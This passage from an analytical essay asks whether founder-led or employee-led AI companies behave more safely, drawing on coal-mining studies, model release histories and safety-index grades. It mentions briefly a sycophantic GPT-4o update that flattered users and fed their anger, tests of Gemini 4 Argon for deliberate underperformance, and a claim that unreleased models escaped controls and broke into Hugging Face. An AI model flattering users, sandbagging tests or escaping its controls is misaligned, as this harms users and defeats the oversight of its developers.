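These studies of injuries and pollution compare listed companies with private ones, or companies with different kinds of shareholders, rather than founders with hired chief executives. The AI companies do not fit neatly into the categories the studies use. Musk's stake in SpaceX is well above the coal study's 25% threshold, but Anthropic's founders hold roughly 9%, which puts their company below it, along with Alphabet and Microsoft. Chen and Wittry admitted that the threshold was arbitrary and got similar results using 5%. Anthropic would be above that lower threshold.

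The explanation for the coal results may apply to AI companies better than the 25% line does. Pichai's performance units reward him for Alphabet's rank, which his directors can see much more easily than whether a laboratory tested a model properly. Directors who understood the testing would need to rely less on pay for results. The same is true of a founder who sets targets for the head of a research team.

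Competition in AI differs from competition in coal, though. Coal producers sell nearly identical products at the market price, so a mine that slows down for repairs can sell its coal the next month. An AI company that delays a model may lose customers for years, which gives both founders and employees a reason to hurry that the coal data doesn't reflect.

A bigger difference is that economists can count injuries and violations. The average mine in the coal study committed 52 violations a year, so a 33% increase is easy to detect. If an AI disaster had a 1% chance of happening each year at a careful company and a 1.33% chance at a careless one, a researcher would need about 17,000 years of records from each kind of company to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards. Anyone comparing AI leaders has to look at more frequent events that might lead to a disaster, such as skipped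 tests or weakened safeguards, much as Chen and Wittry counted violations instead of deaths.

Unlike most workplace injuries, the worst AI harms could also ruin the company that caused them. That should make a founder with a large stake more careful, but the bank chiefs also had large stakes and kept them until the crisis destroyed much of their value. The incentive also stops growing once the damage is large enough to make the company worthless. If a company worth $2 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, a founder with 1% of the shares would lose $20 billion, the same as if the damage had been $2 trillion.

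Leaders may become more careful after a disaster at another company. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* reports that two years after a mining disaster, other mines in the same state had accident rates 18% to 80% lower and productivity 11% lower. Coal companies could learn this way because each disaster left most of the industry intact. AI companies could do the same after a serious but limited accident, but not if the first disaster were too large to recover from.

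## How the two groups have acted on AI safety

AI disasters are too rare to use for comparing the two groups, but companies release models every few months, and each time someone must choose between speed and caution. If money drives those choices, founders with large stakes can be expected to rush when outsiders would bear the harm and hold back when the company would. Employed leaders can be expected to respond less to who bears the harm and more to what their chief executives want.

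The two groups' conduct in 2025 and 2026 fits this prediction poorly. Outside experts graded the large American developers on safety and gave founder-led companies both the highest and the lowest scores, with Google in between.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, and within days anyone could use it through the Gemini app. Developers normally publish a new model with a *model card*, a document that describes the model's abilities, limits and safety test results. Google published its card about three weeks after the experimental release. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome."

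Google replied that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said a detailed technical report would follow only after the 2.5 series was generally available. That report came out in June, about 12 weeks after the public first got access to the model.

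At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include assessing a model's risks before deployment and being open about how they do it. The campaign group PauseAI argued in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that Google broke these commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter making the same complaint. Google said it was meeting its commitments. The dispute is largely about whether an "experimental" model that millions of people can use counts as a release, though the label doesn't change the harm the model might do.

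Google could easily have finished the model card before the release or delayed the release by three weeks. Hassabis ran the laboratory at the time, but Google has not said who approved the release without a card. Company stock was probably not the motive, because a three-week head start for an experimental model could hardly have moved Alphabet's share price. Fear of falling further behind ChatGPT is a better explanation.

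OpenAI did something similar on 14 April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. It said the model did not need one because it was not at the frontier.

### A more cautious launch for Gemini 4 Argon

Google published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* in November 2025, the month it released that model. In 2026 it went further and held back its next major model.

Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's new frontier model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google at first gave the model only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, because hackers might misuse it, and voluntarily gave the US government early access. "Safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach," Kavukcuoglu wrote. Kavukcuoglu announced general access on 13 October.

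Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and describes tests by independent evaluators. Google measured Argon against the danger thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, and looked for signs that the model had recognized a test and deliberately done badly. The report concludes that Argon did not significantly speed up AI research from start to finish, although it automated some parts.

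Google also explained its safety work sooner for Gemini 4 Argon than for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out the company's approach to the model's safety and security on the day of the general release, instead of weeks later.

The delay cost Google 13 days of sales to ordinary customers. Even if Argon brought in $10 billion a year, 13 days of revenue would be about $360 million, which is small beside Alphabet's $132 billion profit in 2025. Kavukcuoglu announced the plan, and Pichai could have overruled him.

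An employed leader ran Google's laboratory both when it published the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card late and when it held Argon back. The basic terms of the job had not changed in those 18 months, so they can't explain the improvement. Argon was more dangerous than Gemini 2.5 Pro, new laws had come into force, and Anthropic had already shown that a company could restrict a model and stay in business.

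### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Microsoft formed its Superintelligence team under Suleyman in November 2025, a month after a new agreement with OpenAI gave it the right to pursue artificial general intelligence on its own. Suleyman called the team's goal "humanist superintelligence," meaning very capable systems that people keep within set limits and apply to particular problems, such as diagnosing disease. He contrasted them with a single system that can improve itself and act autonomously.

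In an interview with Bloomberg that December, Suleyman said Microsoft would stop developing a system that could escape human control. Most executives have not gone this far in public. But Microsoft had already promised in its safety framework to pause development if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce, so the pledge added little to its formal commitments.

There is no public evidence that the pledge has constrained Microsoft. Such evidence might be a training run the company stopped, a published test for deciding whether a system could escape, or an outside body with the power to check. A promise to stop at a dangerous point is also easier to make while competitors are closer to that point. In December 2026, Suleyman said Microsoft was two or three months behind the frontier and gave money as the reason.

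The pledge also covers only what Microsoft builds. The company sells OpenAI's and Anthropic's models too, and would still profit from them if Suleyman stopped developing Microsoft's own. For him to stop, Nadella would have to agree to write off the investment. Nadella has endorsed the principle of human control, but no one knows what he would do if upholding it became expensive.

### Anthropic's refusal and its retreat

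Amodei made what appears to be one of the most expensive safety decisions of 2026. In February, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude. Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and forfeited its contract, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks.

Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million. The company's revenue was then running at about $14 billion a year, so the direct loss was at most 1.4% of one year's sales. The larger danger came when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth retaliated by labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with every company that worked for the military. OpenAI, another founder-led company, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

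The refusal does not seem to have hurt Anthropic for long. Its valuation more than doubled over the next three months, and the publicity brought Claude new users. Amodei could not have been sure of this beforehand, but defying the Pentagon also helped Anthropic recruit staff and win customers who value such stands, so the refusal is mixed evidence of self-sacrifice.

It also left a lot of military work unaffected. According to the Future of Life Institute, when Amodei was interviewed about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used Claude. He maintained that the use had not crossed Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision. Members of the institute's review panel criticized the company's "questionable military engagements."

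In the same week as the refusal, Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 dropped the promise to stop even if competitors did not. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them.

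Amodei's stake and votes were the same for both decisions, but he held firm against the Pentagon and gave way on pausing training. What Anthropic stood to lose may explain the difference. Refusing the Pentagon clearly put a small contract at risk and may have put a larger amount at risk, whereas a pause could have lost Anthropic its place at the frontier. We would expect these choices from a founder whose fortune depends on the company, but also from someone who sincerely believes that the world is safer with Anthropic near the front.

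In the spring of 2026, months before Google restricted Argon, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. The model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and could write working attacks for under $50 a run in the cheapest cases. In June, Anthropic released a successor with more safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Anthropic, which has thin margins, went without general sales of its best model for about two months. This was a greater sacrifice than Google's, which lasted 13 days.

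### Releases at OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI's clearest mistake of 2025 was an update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April, that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The chatbot endorsed users' doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI, the update did well in standard tests and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and it released the update because it gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concerns. Waiting would have done the company little harm, because customers could have kept using the previous version.

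OpenAI did not say who made the final decision. Altman has no known equity in the company, so a large personal stake probably doesn't explain the decision. The company measured popularity precisely but barely measured the harm, much as the mine owners in the coal study paid for output because they could see it. An employed leader who relied on the same figures could have made the same mistake.

At xAI, Musk had more reason to hurry and fewer people who could stop him. The company launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, a day after an earlier version of its chatbot praised Hitler on the social network X. It published no safety report with the new model, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the omission. xAI published a model card about six weeks after the launch, twice as long as Google took to publish one for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

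Delaying Grok 4 might have been costly for xAI, which was spending heavily and raising money while it tried to catch up. But if xAI had tested the model, writing up the results would have taken much less time than building it. Musk presented Grok 4 himself, and no one at the company could have forced him to wait.

xAI has since published more. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) explains that the company uses another AI model to judge undesirable behavior during training and reduces the reward for it. The company measures deception as the rate at which the model knowingly makes false statements. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure that connects a dangerous test result to a decision about release. Without that procedure, Musk can read an alarming result and launch the model anyway.

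### Doubts about the strongest models

In November 2026, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many staff no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources described the debates. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

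Employees who knew the models well told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several felt their leaders no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. These employees probably own stock or options that would fall in value if their company stopped releasing models, which makes their worries more credible. However, these anonymous sources may not represent employees as a whole, because people with strong objections are more likely to talk to a reporter.

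An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us," and pointed out that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. A delay before training costs more than a late model card, since expensive chips may sit idle or be used for less valuable work. Anthropic did not say how long the delay lasted or how much it cost.

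Both companies can also keep a model for their own use. The model can still help with research, as an unreleased version of Claude did when an Anthropic mathematician used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Some of the danger also remains, because an internal model can still escape its controls. Unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A founder who withholds a model from the public may therefore give up less, and prevent less harm, than it seems.

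The Axios article covers only Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's and Microsoft's employees may have fewer doubts, or reporters may not have found them yet.

### How outside experts grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute asked seven independent experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. It published the results in July 2026 and converted the grades to a scale where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0. Seven of the nine companies fit the two groups reasonably well.

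| Company | Who leads it | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founder-owner (Amodei) | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Founder without known equity (Altman) | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Employed leader (Hassabis at the time) | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Founder-owner (Mark Zuckerberg) | 1.32 | D+ |
| xAI | Founder-owner (Musk) | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | Founder-owner (Liang Wenfeng) | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Founder-owner (Arthur Mensch) | 0.33 | F |
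| Microsoft | Employed leader (Suleyman) | – | Not graded |

The founders differ from one another much more than they differ from Google. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI average 1.86, only 0.15 below Google DeepMind, but Anthropic is 2.01 ahead of xAI. Including Meta lowers the founders' average to 1.73, and adding DeepSeek and Mistral lowers it to 1.29. The size of Google's lead therefore depends mainly on which founders we count.

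The scores reflect what companies disclose as well as what they do. The experts relied mostly on public documents and had to assume that company reports were truthful. xAI did not return the institute's questionnaire, for the first time since the index began. This may partly explain its fall to seventh from fourth in the previous edition (Fortune, 2025). The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so Google got no credit for the way it released Argon.

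The sample has only one company with an employed leader, Google DeepMind, so no ranking could have settled whether the type of leader matters. If chance alone ranked the seven graded companies, Google DeepMind would come first one time in seven, or about 14% of the time, so even a first place would not have met the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

A grade for Microsoft would add only limited evidence about how employed leadership affects safety. If the two companies with employed leaders ranked first and second out of eight, that would happen by chance only one time in 28. But Google and Microsoft are also older and richer than most of the others and sell many other products, and any of these differences could produce the same ranking. The companies also copy one another's safety rules and hire one another's staff, so their grades would not be independent.

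The size of a leader's stake might matter more than whether the leader counts as a founder. Of the leaders of the five graded American companies, Altman has no known stake in OpenAI, Pichai has about 0.03% of Alphabet, Amodei 1.3% of Anthropic, Zuckerberg roughly 13% of Meta and Musk 43% of SpaceX. Safety scores tend to fall as these stakes rise. The correlation between the two rankings is –0.7, where –1 would mean exactly opposite orders.

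This correlation fits the argument that a large stake increases the reward for actions whose harm falls on other people, but supports it only weakly. With five companies, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, 23% of the time. Amodei doesn't fit the pattern, since he has the third-largest stake and the best score. Musk and Zuckerberg also have firm control of their companies' votes, so the data can't separate the effect of a large stake from the effect of that control.

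### Rivalry, regulation and other explanations

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and some of them cited competitors as the reason. Rivalry is the best explanation for this shared behavior. If pay or ownership were the main cause, Google should have behaved differently from the others. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the change as the erosion of a voluntary system before governments had built anything durable to replace it.

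The leaders also take similar positions on a joint pause. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development within days of each other in 2026, and Hassabis said he would support a pause too. All three set the condition that other well-resourced developers, including those in China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. None offered to go first, and none defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

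However, Anthropic scores four times as high as xAI even though both compete for the same customers. Company culture, unlike rivalry, can explain this gap. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety and hired people who shared their concerns. Musk built xAI quickly to catch up with companies that had started years earlier.

Ownership can shape culture, though, because a founder who controls a company can hire people who agree with him and ignore people who don't. Founder-led companies should then vary widely, each reflecting its founder's beliefs, while employed leaders should stay closer to what boards and chief executives will accept. The scores are consistent with this, but they include only one employed-led company, so they can't show how much such companies vary.

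Revenue from other products should make caution easier, and it may have helped Google delay Argon. But a company's willingness to delay evidently doesn't depend only on whether it can afford to. Meta also has an enormous advertising business and scored 1.32, while Anthropic has no comparable revenue from other products and held Mythos Preview back for longer.

Regulation probably explains much of the improvement in Google's reporting. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the European Union's AI Act since August 2025. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model they deploy. A three-week delay in reporting, like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, could now break the law. According to the Future of Life Institute, five companies, including Google DeepMind and xAI, published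 or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

Governments have also become willing to interrupt a release. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its launch in June, citing national security. The US government then set up a voluntary process for examining powerful models before release, and Pichai and Amodei both signed an accord at the White House on 29 September, the day before Google announced Argon. A leader who rushes a release now risks having to withdraw the model, so the company bears some of the harm that would otherwise fall only on others. That risk affects a founder with a large stake more than an employee, but it gives both a reason to be careful.

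### Science, mission and self-description

Hassabis has long presented himself as a scientist more than a businessman. He told the Guardian in August 2025 that if it had been up to him, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer and produced more work like AlphaFold. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which DeepMind gave to other scientists for free.

People who worked with Hassabis support part of this account. Several said he had deliberately made winning a Nobel one of DeepMind's objectives. More than 20 DeepMind researchers and engineers worked on using AI for financial trading, after early talks with the investment manager BlackRock, but Hassabis gave the project little priority and it gradually ended. Markets also proved difficult to predict, so a lack of interest in profit may not have been the only reason it ended.

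Alphabet paid for these choices through DeepMind, which spent more than $9.6 billion of Google's money on its operations over the five years to 2024. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, scientific prestige is a private benefit that an employee enjoys at shareholders' expense. The agency problem may have helped the public in this case, because AlphaFold is more useful to most people than another trading program. But the desire to be first to a great discovery can also lead a scientist to hurry.

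One episode suggests that a love of science does not always lead to caution. Around 2019, according to people familiar with the conversation, an OpenAI executive proposed that whichever laboratory came close to artificial general intelligence should tell the other, and the two should then work together so that neither would cut corners on safety. Hassabis preferred to carry on alone. Some who know him say he believes he is the scientist best placed to develop AI safely.

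Hassabis's priorities also changed with his job. After Pichai put him in charge of the merged laboratory in 2023, he told colleagues that he was committed to launching products. In September 2025, a month after he said he wished AI had stayed in the laboratory, Google's image editor Nano Banana brought 13 million first-time users to the Gemini app in four days. He may have meant what he said but lacked the power to act on it, or been unwilling to resign over it.

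Founders make similar claims. Amodei says Anthropic exists to help the world through the arrival of powerful AI, and Altman says OpenAI's purpose is to benefit humanity. Such statements, like Suleyman's promise about systems that might escape control, attract employees and reassure customers, so even a leader who cared only about money would have good reason to make them. The Future of Life Institute judged that leaders' reassuring messages diverged from commercial conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, a criticism that applies to one employed leader and two founders.

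Musk has warned about AI for longer than most of these leaders. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of the most powerful models for at least six months, and he incorporated xAI the same month. His fear may well have been sincere, because he seems to have concluded, like Hassabis, that a dangerous technology would be safer in his own hands.
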